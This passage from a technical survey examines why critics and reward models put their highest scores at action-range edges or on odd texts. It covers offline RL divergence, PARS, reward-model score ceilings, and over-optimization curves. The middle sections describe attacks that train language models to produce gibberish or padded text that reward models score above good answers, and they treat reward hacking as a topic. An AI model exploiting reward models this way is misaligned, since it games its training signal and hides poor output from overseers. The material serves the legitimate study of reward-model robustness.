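With inverted gradients, a parameter at its upper limit receives any downward gradient in full, so it can leave the limit as soon as the critic's slope changes sign. But the method does not move the critic's maximum, and if the critic's estimate keeps rising with power, the power converges to 100. The comparison used only two agents per remedy, but five more agents trained with inverted gradients also learned to score, and three of the seven scored more reliably than the program that won the 2012 RoboCup championship.

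In *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured how large a policy's raw outputs become before tanh squashes them into the allowed range. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC), which normally rewards the policy for entropy (randomness in its choices), with and without that reward on two simulated robots. For Humanoid, which has 17 action components, the raw outputs without the entropy reward were mostly outside the range from −10 to 10 in the component they plotted, and the actions stayed at their limits. With the reward, the outputs were mostly between −1.5 and 1.5, and the robot performed much better. For Walker, which has six components, the outputs stayed between about −1 and 1 either way, and the entropy reward made little difference to performance.

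Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to lost exploration. A robot learns about other actions by adding small random changes to its outputs, but when the outputs are large, these changes barely affect the action. For example, tanh(10) and tanh(9.7) are equal to seven decimal places. They replaced the entropy reward with a rule that divides all the outputs by their average absolute size whenever that average exceeds 1. Raw outputs of 12, −9 and 15 become 1, −0.75 and 1.25, and after squashing the actions are 0.76, −0.64 and 0.85 of their limits. This rule and inverted gradients both matched SAC on five simulated robots.

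### Actions inside and outside the range of the data

In these experiments, the agent could try its chosen action and learn from the result. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset, so it can't correct the critic's errors about actions missing from the data by trying them.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* introduces a method called PARS for this setting. The method distinguishes unrecorded actions inside the convex hull of the recorded ones from those outside it. If the recorded actions in some state are close to −0.5 and 0.5, the action 0 is inside the hull and 0.9 is outside. This distinction is an idealization, because a recording of a robot seldom contains exactly the same state twice. In practice, the critic combines information from similar states.

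The PARS team measured where the critic's highest-valued actions were in D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. The table shows the average size of those actions as a share of the largest possible size, which is at a corner of the box. The last column is for critics with layer normalization, which rescales each layer's activations separately for each input so that they have zero mean and a fixed spread.

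| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-valued actions, plain critic | Highest-valued actions, with layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopping robot, partly trained | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robotic hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot in a small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot in a very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A size of 0.98 means that nearly all the components are close to their limits. The four-legged robot's actions have eight components, and an action with one component at its limit and the others at zero has a size of 0.35. The highest-valued actions were therefore close to corners of the box, as expected from the corner argument for a ReLU network with few kinks. Critics with layer normalization are not piecewise linear, but their highest-valued actions were just as close to the corners.

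In this test, the training target for each recorded step was the reward plus γ times the critic's output at the next recorded action, so training never used the critic's own maximum. The critic's shape outside the data was therefore enough to put its maximum at the edge. The table doesn't show how well the edge actions worked.

### When the critic trains on its own maximum

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an overestimate at an untried action spreads to earlier states because the usual training targets are computed from the network's own outputs, which is called bootstrapping.

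The error can also grow. Suppose a state always leads back to itself and gives a reward of 0 for every action between 0 and 1, so all true Q-values are 0. Suppose also that the critic is Q(a) = w·a, where w is small and positive, and that the only recorded action is 0.5. If the policy picks the action with the highest Q-value, which is 1, then with γ = 0.9 the training target is 0.9w. The critic's output at the recorded action is only 0.5w, so training increases w and the error grows.

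1. The highest-valued action is 1, at the edge, so the target is 0.9·Q(1) = 0.9w.
2. The critic's output at the recorded action is only 0.5w, so training raises w.
3. If w rises by 0.2, the output at the recorded action rises by 0.1 but the target rises by 0.18. The gap is now wider than before.

The estimates grow forever even though there is no reward. If the target used the recorded action instead, it would be 0.45w, which is less than the output, so w would shrink to its correct value of zero.

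Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, call this loop self-excitation and analyse it for ReLU critics with the neural tangent kernel K(x, y), the effect of a training step at x on the output at y. For a single recorded input x whose target uses the input x*, the loop runs away if

γ·K(x, x*) > K(x, x).

In the example, K is the product of the two actions, so the left side is 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45 and the right side is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With many recorded steps, the test becomes whether a matrix built from these kernel values has an eigenvalue with a positive real part.

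Policies trained on ReLU value networks are prone to going to the edge of the allowed actions because the networks' kernel grows with distance. In a wide network with one hidden layer, Yue and colleagues found that a training step at (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as the output at (0.1, 0.2). They attribute this to the networks' linear behaviour far from the data. In their experiments, the highest-valued actions always moved to the border of the allowed set. Once the actions reach the border, the input x* stops changing and each update reinforces the last.

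A small task tests the loop itself. An agent moves around a plane using eight possible moves, all rewards are zero, and the data are 100 random state–action pairs. The true value is again zero everywhere, but the critic's estimates grew without bound. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to the inverse of the error between steps 450 and 500 and predicted from it that the estimates would become infinite at step 605, which is when the network crashed. Because the agent has only eight moves to choose from, this task can't show where in a continuous range of actions the maximum lies.

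On the D4RL robots, the estimates of a three-layer critic grew with the cube of the number of training steps, as the theory predicts for Adam, the usual optimizer. These runs did not use a common safeguard, which is to compute the targets with a slowly updated copy of the critic. But the values also diverged when Yue and colleagues trained complete offline methods on a small random share of the data. With 1% of the recorded steps, the methods scored 50 to 150 points in total over nine tasks, on a scale where an expert would score about 900.

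Layer normalization, which limits how large the critic's output can become, stopped the divergence. With 1% of the data, it raised the total score of TD3+BC from 70 to 228 and that of CQL from 50 to 300. With all the data, it made little difference. Weight decay and dropout did not prevent divergence in the same test. Keeping the policy close to the recorded actions did, but in a large maze task, a strong constraint made the policy copy poor recordings, and it never left the maze. A weak constraint worked at first, but then the values diverged and the score fell to zero. Combining the weak constraint with layer normalization gave stable results.

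Layer normalization thus limits the height of the critic's maximum, but the PARS measurements show that the maximum can stay at the edge.

### Lowering the critic outside the data

PARS makes two changes to TD3+BC, which trains the actor to maximize the critic's value but penalizes it for departing from the recorded action. One change multiplies all rewards by a constant, up to 10,000, and uses layer normalization in the critic. Scaling the rewards before training, unlike rescaling a trained critic, can change which action has the highest value, because the network learns a different function.

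The paper uses a staircase to explain why. Five flat steps can approximate y = x between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.2. With the same five steps, the error for y = 5x is up to 1, and reducing it to 0.2 takes 25 steps. Layer normalization prevents the critic from simply scaling up its internal signals, so a larger reward scale similarly requires it to distinguish more finely between actions. In three maze datasets, raising the scale from 1 to 100 cut the share of units that output zero from more than 90% to between 54% and 58%.

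When the critic distinguishes actions more finely, a training step on a recorded action changes its values for unrecorded actions less. A new critic outputs values close to zero. Positive targets raise these values near the data, while values far from the data stay lower. The method therefore relies on positive targets, and if penalties outweigh rewards in a task, the team recommends shifting the rewards so that the total is positive.

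In the team's test with examples only inside a disc, layer normalization alone reduced the high outputs outside the disc but left them above those inside. Adding a target scale of 100 reduced them further. But the target is proportional to the distance from the centre and keeps rising outside the disc, so a network that continued the trend would be right. The test shows that the method suppresses values where data are missing, whether or not they are correct. The paper defends this by arguing that a network has no information about the trend beyond its data.

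The other change in PARS is the penalty on impossible actions, which trains the critic to output the lowest possible total reward far outside the allowed range. If the smallest reward is −1 and γ is 0.99, that total is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. Penalizing only distant actions keeps the penalty from distorting the values of allowed ones, and scores fell when the penalized actions were closer. The penalty's weight also affected the score, which on one maze dataset was 72.5 with a weight of 0.0001, 92.0 with 0.001 and 40.5 with 1. In the team's reference code, every component of a penalized action is far out of range, so no example covers an action that is out of range in only one joint.

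Scores on D4RL run from about 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert. The table gives averages over the datasets in each group.

| Tasks | TD3+BC | Best of the other nine methods | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes (8 datasets) | 20.5 | 60.6 | 81.6 |
| Robotic hand (8 datasets) | 64.7 | 75.0 | 79.9 |
| Running and hopping robots (12 datasets) | 58.2 | 76.3 | 77.3 |

PARS also combines several critics and tunes about ten settings for each dataset, so the two changes don't account for the whole gain. With one setting for all the mazes, it still averages about 78. In tests that removed one part of the method at a time, larger reward scales helped consistently only with layer normalization. The penalty also helped, though less at large reward scales, and combining the two changes worked best. When training continued with new trials, dropping the penalty made learning unstable.

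### Are the edge actions mistakes?

An action at the limit can be the right one. Hausknecht and Stone note that it is reasonable for a critic to favour faster dashes, and their successful agents dashed at almost full power. Lin (2025), in *Beyond Distributions*, examined a trained SAC policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. For 46.4% of the policy's raw outputs, the slope of tanh was below 0.05, which puts the action within about 2.5% of a limit. SAC still scored 12,540 on this robot, close to the 12,750 of Lin's own method, which avoids squashing. So the sizes in the PARS table do not prove that the critic was wrong.

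A direct test requires knowing the true value of each action. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) sets up such a test with ten actions whose true rewards are known, and only some of the actions appear in the data. Choosing an action that is not in the data counts as harmful only if its true reward is lower than that of the best action in the data. The evidence for robots is less direct.

*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests several ways of steering a policy's actions up the critic's slope. The variant that used the critic's slope at actions outside the data reached the highest predicted values, and its actions were the farthest from the recorded ones. These actions did not perform well, though they should have performed best if the critic had been right about them.

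The PARS ablations support the same conclusion. The penalty supplies no information about allowed actions and only bends the critic downward outside the allowed range. This would do harm if the upward slopes toward the edge were correct, but scores rose. The ablations also add the penalty to IQL, a method that learns only from recorded actions and never evaluates its critic on others. There the penalty made almost no difference, with scores of 83.0 without it and 81.1 with it on one maze, and 60.4 and 60.6 on another, as expected if it works by making unrecorded actions less attractive. The reward scaling did help IQL, raising the same two scores from 66.5 and 45.4 to 83.0 and 60.4, so part of PARS's advantage probably comes from fitting the recorded actions better.

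The benefit also depends on the task. PARS's lead was largest in the mazes and only one point on the running and hopping robots. On HalfCheetah, it scored below SAC-N, a method that uses many critics, on three of four datasets. This may be because full torque is often right for that robot, but the experiments don't test this explanation.

Recent methods try to avoid penalizing good unseen actions along with bad ones. *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (Shimizu, Levine and colleagues, 2024) lowers the critic's values only for actions far from the recorded ones, because networks interpolate much better than they extrapolate. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) sorts unseen actions into beneficial and detrimental ones and finds higher Q-values for the beneficial group. Those Q-values come from the learned critic, so confirming that the actions are good would require trying them or knowing their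 true values.

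## Where do the reward models of language models score highest?

An optimizer can push each number in a robot's action to its limit, but it cannot scale up a language model's response in the same way, because the response is text. Reward models for text usually also have a built-in maximum score, so their scores do not literally rise along a line to infinity. The highest score belongs to one of a finite number of texts, and the important question is what kind of text that is.

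### Why the score has a ceiling

A reward model splits the prompt and the response into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, whose layers combine information from different tokens. Developers usually start from an existing language model and add a linear layer that turns its output into one number (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*). They then train the network on pairs of responses with the Bradley–Terry rule from the first section.

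The linear layer typically reads the transformer's features at the last token. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, write the score as

r = w·h + b,

where h is the list of d features, w the list of scoring weights and b a constant. In a plain ReLU network, h could grow without limit. But in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, which are the starting point for many open reward models, a normalization step comes just before the scoring layer. It divides the features by their root mean square and then multiplies each one by a fixed factor, which we can count as part of w.

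Suppose there are two features with raw values 3 and 4. Their root mean square is 3.54, so the normalized values are 0.85 and 1.13. Raw values of 300 and 400 give exactly the same result. The normalized list always has length √d, which is 1.41 here, so only its direction can change the score:

r = b + ‖w‖·√d·cos θ.

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, and θ is the angle between w and h. The cosine lies between −1 and 1, so no text can score more than ‖w‖·√d above b. With d = 4,096 features, as in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and ‖w‖ = 1, every score lies within 64 points of b. This ceiling is part of the network, unlike the squashing that some developers apply to scores during training.

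The score also has a maximum simply because a prompt has finitely many possible responses. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a limit of 2,048 tokens per response, there are about 10^10,460 of them, and at least one has the highest score, with or without normalization. Without a length limit, there would be infinitely many responses. Normalization would still bound their scores, but the scores could approach a supremum that no response reaches.

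### Scoring every one-token answer

For the shortest texts, the true maximum can be found by trying them all. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

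Christian and colleagues print rankings for two models in their main text, and the highest-scoring tokens on both were sensible. "LOVE" came first on a small Gemma-based model, with a score of about 4.6, and "wonder" and "hope" were close behind. On a Llama-based model from the same developer, "freedom" came first with 3.4. The average token scored −5.3 on the first model and −6.8 on the second, and both top tokens were more than six standard deviations above average. Fragments of computer code filled much of the bottom of the Llama-based ranking, but "homosexuals" was there too. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear unusually often in the rejected responses of the training data.

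The same study also compared the models' rankings of things, people and concepts with rankings made by about 12,500 people on a website. The rank correlation averaged 0.29 between people and models, and 0.55 between pairs of models. Five of the models scored "Unconditional love" highest, but one scored "Sports bra" highest and another the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach".

The highest-scoring word depends partly on the language model from which the reward model was trained. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question. Compared with Llama-based models, Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher and words about achievement, such as "success" and "skills", lower. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward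 models from Gemma and Llama on identical preference data. It was already present in the probabilities that the original language models assigned to these words.

Longer answers are too numerous to try one by one, so Christian, Kirk and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient, a search that repeatedly swaps single tokens using the gradient of the score. On the small Gemma-based model, the best three-token answer to the same question was the word "LIFE" with some formatting marks. It scored 9.4, about twice as much as the best single token. When they removed "in one word" from the question, a search over roughly twenty tokens found a string that scored 9.7 and ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" These searches can miss the best answer, so the true maximum may be higher and the text that reaches it stranger.

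### Bad answers with high scores

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained language models to produce such failures. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to turn an ordinary 8-billion-parameter chat model into an attacker. The attacker's reward is the target reward model's score minus about ten times the score from a second reward model, but it gets this reward only if the target's score is above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. The attacker therefore learns to write texts that score well on the target and very badly on the second model.

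The team attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the target model scored the attacker's text above a response the judges considered better. Four people judged 50 samples for each method, without knowing which method produced each one. The last column shows a simpler attack, which trains a policy on the target model's score for three times as long as is useful.

| Reward model | High-scoring answers included | Adv-RM success | Success of training too long |
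|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repetitions of the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Text without punctuation | 79% | 18% |

When a large language model acted as the judge, the success rate on the 70B model fell to 71% or 24%, depending on the judge. Adv-RM searches for answers on which two reward models disagree, not for the highest possible score, so it misses bad answers that both models score highly.

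Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, came closer to that, because their attacker, a language model, maximized only the target reward model's score. A language model normally writes readable text, which limits what it can discover, so they replaced each token it wrote with another according to a fixed rule and gave the result to the reward model. They trained the attacker with reinforcement learning to raise the garbled text's score, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. One rule looked up each token's number in a different vocabulary, and the other shuffled a single vocabulary at random.

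| Text scored by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.4 |
| Answers by GPT-5 | 17.5 |
| Gibberish found with the first rule | 33.6 |
| Gibberish found with the second rule | 43.8 |

This reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of such models. All 800 responses from the second attack scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker answered with repeated programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with scraps of several languages. This response scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

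The shuffled text scored −18.2 on average before training, so the high scores came from the search, as they did for the worst-case noise of Hein and colleagues.

### Length as a direction

The only obvious way for a text to grow is to get longer. A length limit then acts like the edge of a box, and if the score rises with length, the highest-scoring texts should reach that limit.

Several early reward models scored longer texts higher. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2023 finding by Shen and colleagues that standard reward models had learned length as a shortcut and scored longer responses higher even when the extra text did not make them more helpful. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists writing style, and length in particular, as the feature that policies most commonly exploit.

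The effect of response length on the score can be weak. *PIKA* (2025) analysed 5,000 prompts with five responses each. The longest response received the highest score on 30.8% of prompts, against the 20% expected by chance. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, so length accounts for about a tenth of the variation in scores.

In some newer reward models, the preference for long answers has reversed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong answer of about 180 words and a correct answer padded to about 480 words. The oldest model was no better than chance at choosing between the two short answers, but it usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models scored the short wrong answer above the padded correct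 one more often than they should have. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the advantage of long answers, and apparently overcorrected. Subtracting 0.1·x2 from g would overcorrect in the same way, changing the slope from 0.05 to −0.05.

The score also need not change steadily with length. Zhang and colleagues cut the gibberish from their first attack at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each piece. Up to 1,792 tokens, the average score stayed below that of GPT-5's answers. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, it jumped from about 7 to above 30. The attacker had trained with a limit of 2,048 tokens, so it may have learned a pattern that raises the score only when complete. A straight line fitted to the shorter pieces would not have predicted the jump.

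A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to length. *CoLD* (2025) does this for reward models that score the individual steps of a mathematical solution, because their outputs can level off or become unstable on steps far longer than those in training. If no text scores above B before the penalty, and the penalty is c points per token, a text of n tokens gets at most B − c·n. This eventually falls below the score of any given short answer, so the best text has a limited length even without a token limit.

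In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a length penalty of 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens on the reward model that Zhang and colleagues attacked. At the lower rate, a 2,048-token text loses 82 points, far more than the gibberish gained. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters as the policy and repeated each training run with four random seeds.

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. Fein and colleagues had already found that this reward model, like the other four they tested, scored wrong answers higher when they were stated without hedging. Hedges also take up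 tokens, so a policy penalized for length may drop them first, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

### Over-optimization curves

The searches above look for extreme scores, whereas ordinary training moves toward them gradually. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how response quality changes along the way. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels. They then optimized responses against a proxy and recorded the gold score.

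They used two kinds of optimization. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the distribution of responses had moved from the starting one by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, and defined d = √KL. For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The gold score, measured from its starting value, followed

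- d·(α − β·d) for best-of-n sampling,
- d·(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise at first and later fall. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-n curve would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 responses. The team fitted the best-of-n formula to data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000.

Meanwhile, the proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to d. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

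The fall in the gold score is more informative than the gap between the gold and proxy scores. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score. This effect, the optimizer's curse, makes the gains smaller than they look but does not make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that there is some other failure.

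They found no equally clean rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows like

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. The reason is simple if the gold scores of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N draws is about σ·√(2·log N) above the average. Selecting it costs a divergence of about log N, so a limit of K allows a gain of at most σ·√(2K). And M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so even someone who used them perfectly could not beat the best of 2M draws.

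The achievable gain therefore grows slowly with more data. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons doubles log M and raises the gain by about 41%, provided that K also grows. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

In one theoretical model, comparisons give no information about responses they don't include, so choosing one of those responses brings neither gain nor loss on average. Real reward models can do worse. Adv-RM's high-scoring answers, for example, were much worse than ordinary ones.

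### Extrapolation, or faults learned from the data?

Some of the failures above appear on texts like the training examples, so they come from the data or from how the network learned the examples. Others appear only on unfamiliar texts and are failures of extrapolation, though the extrapolation needn't be linear.

The length effects that Fein and colleagues measured come from the training data. Their padded answers were ordinary, correct mathematics, and the sign of the effect changed when developers changed the data. The low scores for words about minorities probably come from the data too. According to Lamparth and colleagues, more comparisons of the same kind don't necessarily remove such faults, because many reward functions fit the same preferences. If the better answer is usually also the longer one, the comparisons don't show whether people wanted quality or length.

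People rarely compare strings of shuffled tokens, so the preference data would not directly train a network to score such gibberish highly. Bukharin and colleagues also trained two reward models on the same preferences with different random seeds. On ordinary responses, the disagreement between the two models was almost uncorrelated with the gold score (−0.05). On Adv-RM's responses, the correlation was −0.70, so the responses they disagreed on most tended to be poor. The data had left the scores of these responses undetermined, so they depended on the random seed, much as the leftover slope in g depended on random initialization. Attacks on one commercial-scale reward model also rarely worked on another.

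Miao and colleagues found a similar pattern in reward models trained with their method, which is designed to discard information irrelevant to preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model lay far from the ordinary model's responses in the space of learned features, but the same trained policy's normal responses did not.

If unfamiliarity is the cause, penalizing it should help. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses to school mathematics problems. Large prediction errors indicate atypical responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of the error from the reward model's score. They used best-of-n sampling with up to 512 responses and checked the final answers against the correct ones.

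| How the response is chosen | School mathematics, best n → n = 512 | Hard reasoning tasks, best n → n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward score | 79.3% → 71.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Highest score after the penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Most typical response, ignoring the score | 81.3% → 80.3% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the fall on school mathematics and about half of it on the harder tasks. But choosing the most typical response (last row), which uses the reward model's internal features but ignores its score, worked almost as well as the penalty on school mathematics and better on the harder tasks. Typical answers may be correct more often, in which case the penalty would help even if the reward model's errors had nothing to do with unfamiliar texts.

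Retraining doesn't separate the two explanations either. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an Adv-RM answer marked as the worse response. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, and reinforcement learning could run for about three times as many steps before quality fell. This fits both explanations, because the new examples filled a gap in the data, as one labelled example at (0, 100) would for g, but correct labels would also repair a fault learned from misleading data. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the attacker's answers were too similar.

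Some faults fit neither category well. For example, the preference for "love" or "freedom" comes from pretraining, before the network sees any comparisons. A policy can also combine the two kinds of failure. If a reward model learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, a policy can follow that rule and write answers longer than any that people compared.

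## Can a network be built or trained so that it stops growing?

A designer can change the network instead of restricting the search. Keeping the weights small, using hidden units that level off and normalizing the activations all limit how high the output can go. For an optimizer, however, it matters more whether they also move the maximum.

### Shrinking the slopes

Weight decay adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, so each training step pulls every weight slightly toward zero. Suppose the two output weights of g that handle x2 start at 0.05 and −0.05, and only weight decay changes them. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, each step multiplies them by 0.99999, and after 100,000 steps they are about 0.018 and −0.018. On the box where x2 runs from −10 to 10, the maximum drops from 1.5 to 1.18 but stays at (1, 10). Decay brings the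 slope in x2 closer to zero, but the slope stays positive, so without the box the supremum is still infinite.

If the data contain an upward trend, weight decay weakens the trend without reversing it. In the earlier examples of f between 0 and 0.8, y = x. Fitting a slope s by minimizing the mean squared error plus λ·s² gives s = 0.213/(0.213 + λ), where 0.213 is the mean of x² over this interval. This slope is positive for every positive λ. With λ = 0.1 it is 0.68, so the prediction at x = 10 is 6.8 instead of 10.

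A steepness limit works in a similar way. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance D never changes the output by more than L·D. An input at distance D from a training example therefore scores at most L·D more than that example, which limits the height over a bounded region. But the limit doesn't stop growth, because a line with slope 0.05 satisfies every limit of 0.05 or more. The steepest slope of g is √(1 + 0.05²), about 1.00125, so dividing g by that number gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and leaves the maximum where it was.

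### What the smallest weights select

Many networks can fit the same examples exactly, and weight decay favours the ones with the smallest weights. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes all the functions that these smallest-weight networks can represent when they have one input and one hidden layer. The networks also have a linear term ax + b, and weight decay does not apply to this term or to the biases.

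A unit v·ReLU(wx + c) changes the slope by |v·w| at its kink. For a fixed product v·w, the penalty ½(w² + v²) is smallest when |w| = |v|, where it equals |v·w|. The smallest total penalty for a function is therefore the sum of the sizes of its slope changes. A kink outside the data would add to this sum without improving the fit, so the function continues the straight line through the last two examples on each side.

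Training on examples of f at 0, 0.4 and 0.8 therefore still gives the line y = x, which rises forever, while examples at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 give the correct peak.

The slope at each end depends on only two labels. If the true function is flat and the labels contain independent noise, each end is equally likely to rise or fall. With at least four examples, the chance that neither end rises is 1/4, the same as in the earlier coin-flip estimate for one input.

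Networks usually have no separate linear term, and without one, a function with the smallest weights can also level off beyond the examples. ReLU(x), which rises forever, and 0.8 − ReLU(0.8 − x), which is level above 0.8, both fit the examples between 0 and 0.8 with the smallest possible penalty, 1. A function that turned and fell after 0.8 would need larger weights.

Hanin considers it plausible, but unproven, that gradient descent with gradually vanishing weight decay finds these functions. When they fit m evenly spaced examples between 0 and 1 of a function whose steepness is at most L, their error in that interval is at most 2L/m. This limit on the error does not show whether they are bounded outside the interval.

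### Hidden units that level off

The output of a network with one hidden layer of tanh units can't exceed the output bias plus the sum of the absolute values of the output weights. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves that tanh networks of any depth approach a constant along every ray.

Replacing 0.05·x2 in g with 0.05·tanh(x2) changes the output by less than 0.00002 at any training example, so both versions fit the data almost equally well. On the box, the maximum falls from 1.5 to 1.05 but is still at (1, 10). Without the box, the supremum is 1.05 instead of infinity, and the output approaches it only as x2 grows without limit.

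The training data don't determine where the output levels off. The sigmoid network fitted to x², for example, levelled off at more than twice the highest value in its data.

Saturating networks can also have interior peaks. For example, tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) peaks at x = 0 and falls toward zero on both sides.

Bounding the output can also move the maximum if something else counteracts the growth. Suppose we subtract a penalty of 0.01 per unit of x2, for example for energy use. The original g still rises by 0.04 per unit after the penalty, so it has no maximum. The tanh version peaks at x2 ≈ 1.44, where its slope before the penalty has fallen to 0.01.

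### Layer normalization in the simplest case

Layer normalization replaces each activation h in a layer by

(h − μ)/√(σ² + ε),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the layer's activations for that input, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a layer has two activations, x and 0, the mean is x/2 and the variance is x²/4. The first activation becomes

(x/2)/√(x²/4 + ε) = x/√(x² + 4ε).

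With ε = 0.01, which is larger than usual, this is 0.45 at x = 0.1, 0.98 at x = 1 and 0.9998 at x = 10. It always increases but never reaches 1. Normalization has therefore bounded the output, but the supremum is still at infinity, and the highest point on any interval is still at the right edge.

With more activations, the location can change too, because normalization divides every activation by a spread that grows with the largest of them. Suppose we insert normalization after g's hidden layer and keep the weights. At (1, x2), with x2 positive, the four units output 1, 0, x2 and 0. Ignoring ε, the network's output is then

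(5 + 1.2·x2)/√(3 − 2·x2 + 3·x2²).

| x2 | Original g at (1, x2) | With normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.025 | 3.38 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 0.70 |

The output now peaks near x2 = 0.53, because a large x2 outweighs the contribution of x1. A network trained with normalization would have different weights, so it might not behave this way. In the PARS measurements, trained critics' highest-valued actions were as close to the corners with normalization as without it.

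### One normalization layer in a very wide network

In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne study infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error. Averaged over random starting weights, the prediction of such a network is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y.

Here y is the list of training labels, K is the matrix of neural tangent kernel values between each pair of training inputs, and k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each training input.

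Without normalization, the kernel grows with distance from the origin. The paper proves that |f(x)| is then unbounded for some training sets. In its construction, any two training inputs are less than 90 degrees apart as seen from the origin, and at least one label isn't zero. The prediction is proportional to the labels, so if it falls without limit, flipping the sign of every label makes it rise without limit. The theorem doesn't imply that this happens for every training set.

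With at least one normalization layer, K(x, x) never exceeds some constant C, which leads to a bound on the prediction. A kernel value is a dot product of two feature lists, ψ(x)·ψ(x′). The prediction can therefore be written as ψ(x)·v, where v is a weighted sum of the training inputs' feature lists and has length √(yᵀK⁻¹y). The length of ψ(x) is √K(x, x), which is at most √C. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

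|f(x)| ≤ √(C·yᵀK⁻¹y).

The quantity yᵀK⁻¹y is large if the labels are large or if inputs with very different labels are similar under the kernel. The bound doesn't depend on x, so it holds at any distance from the data.

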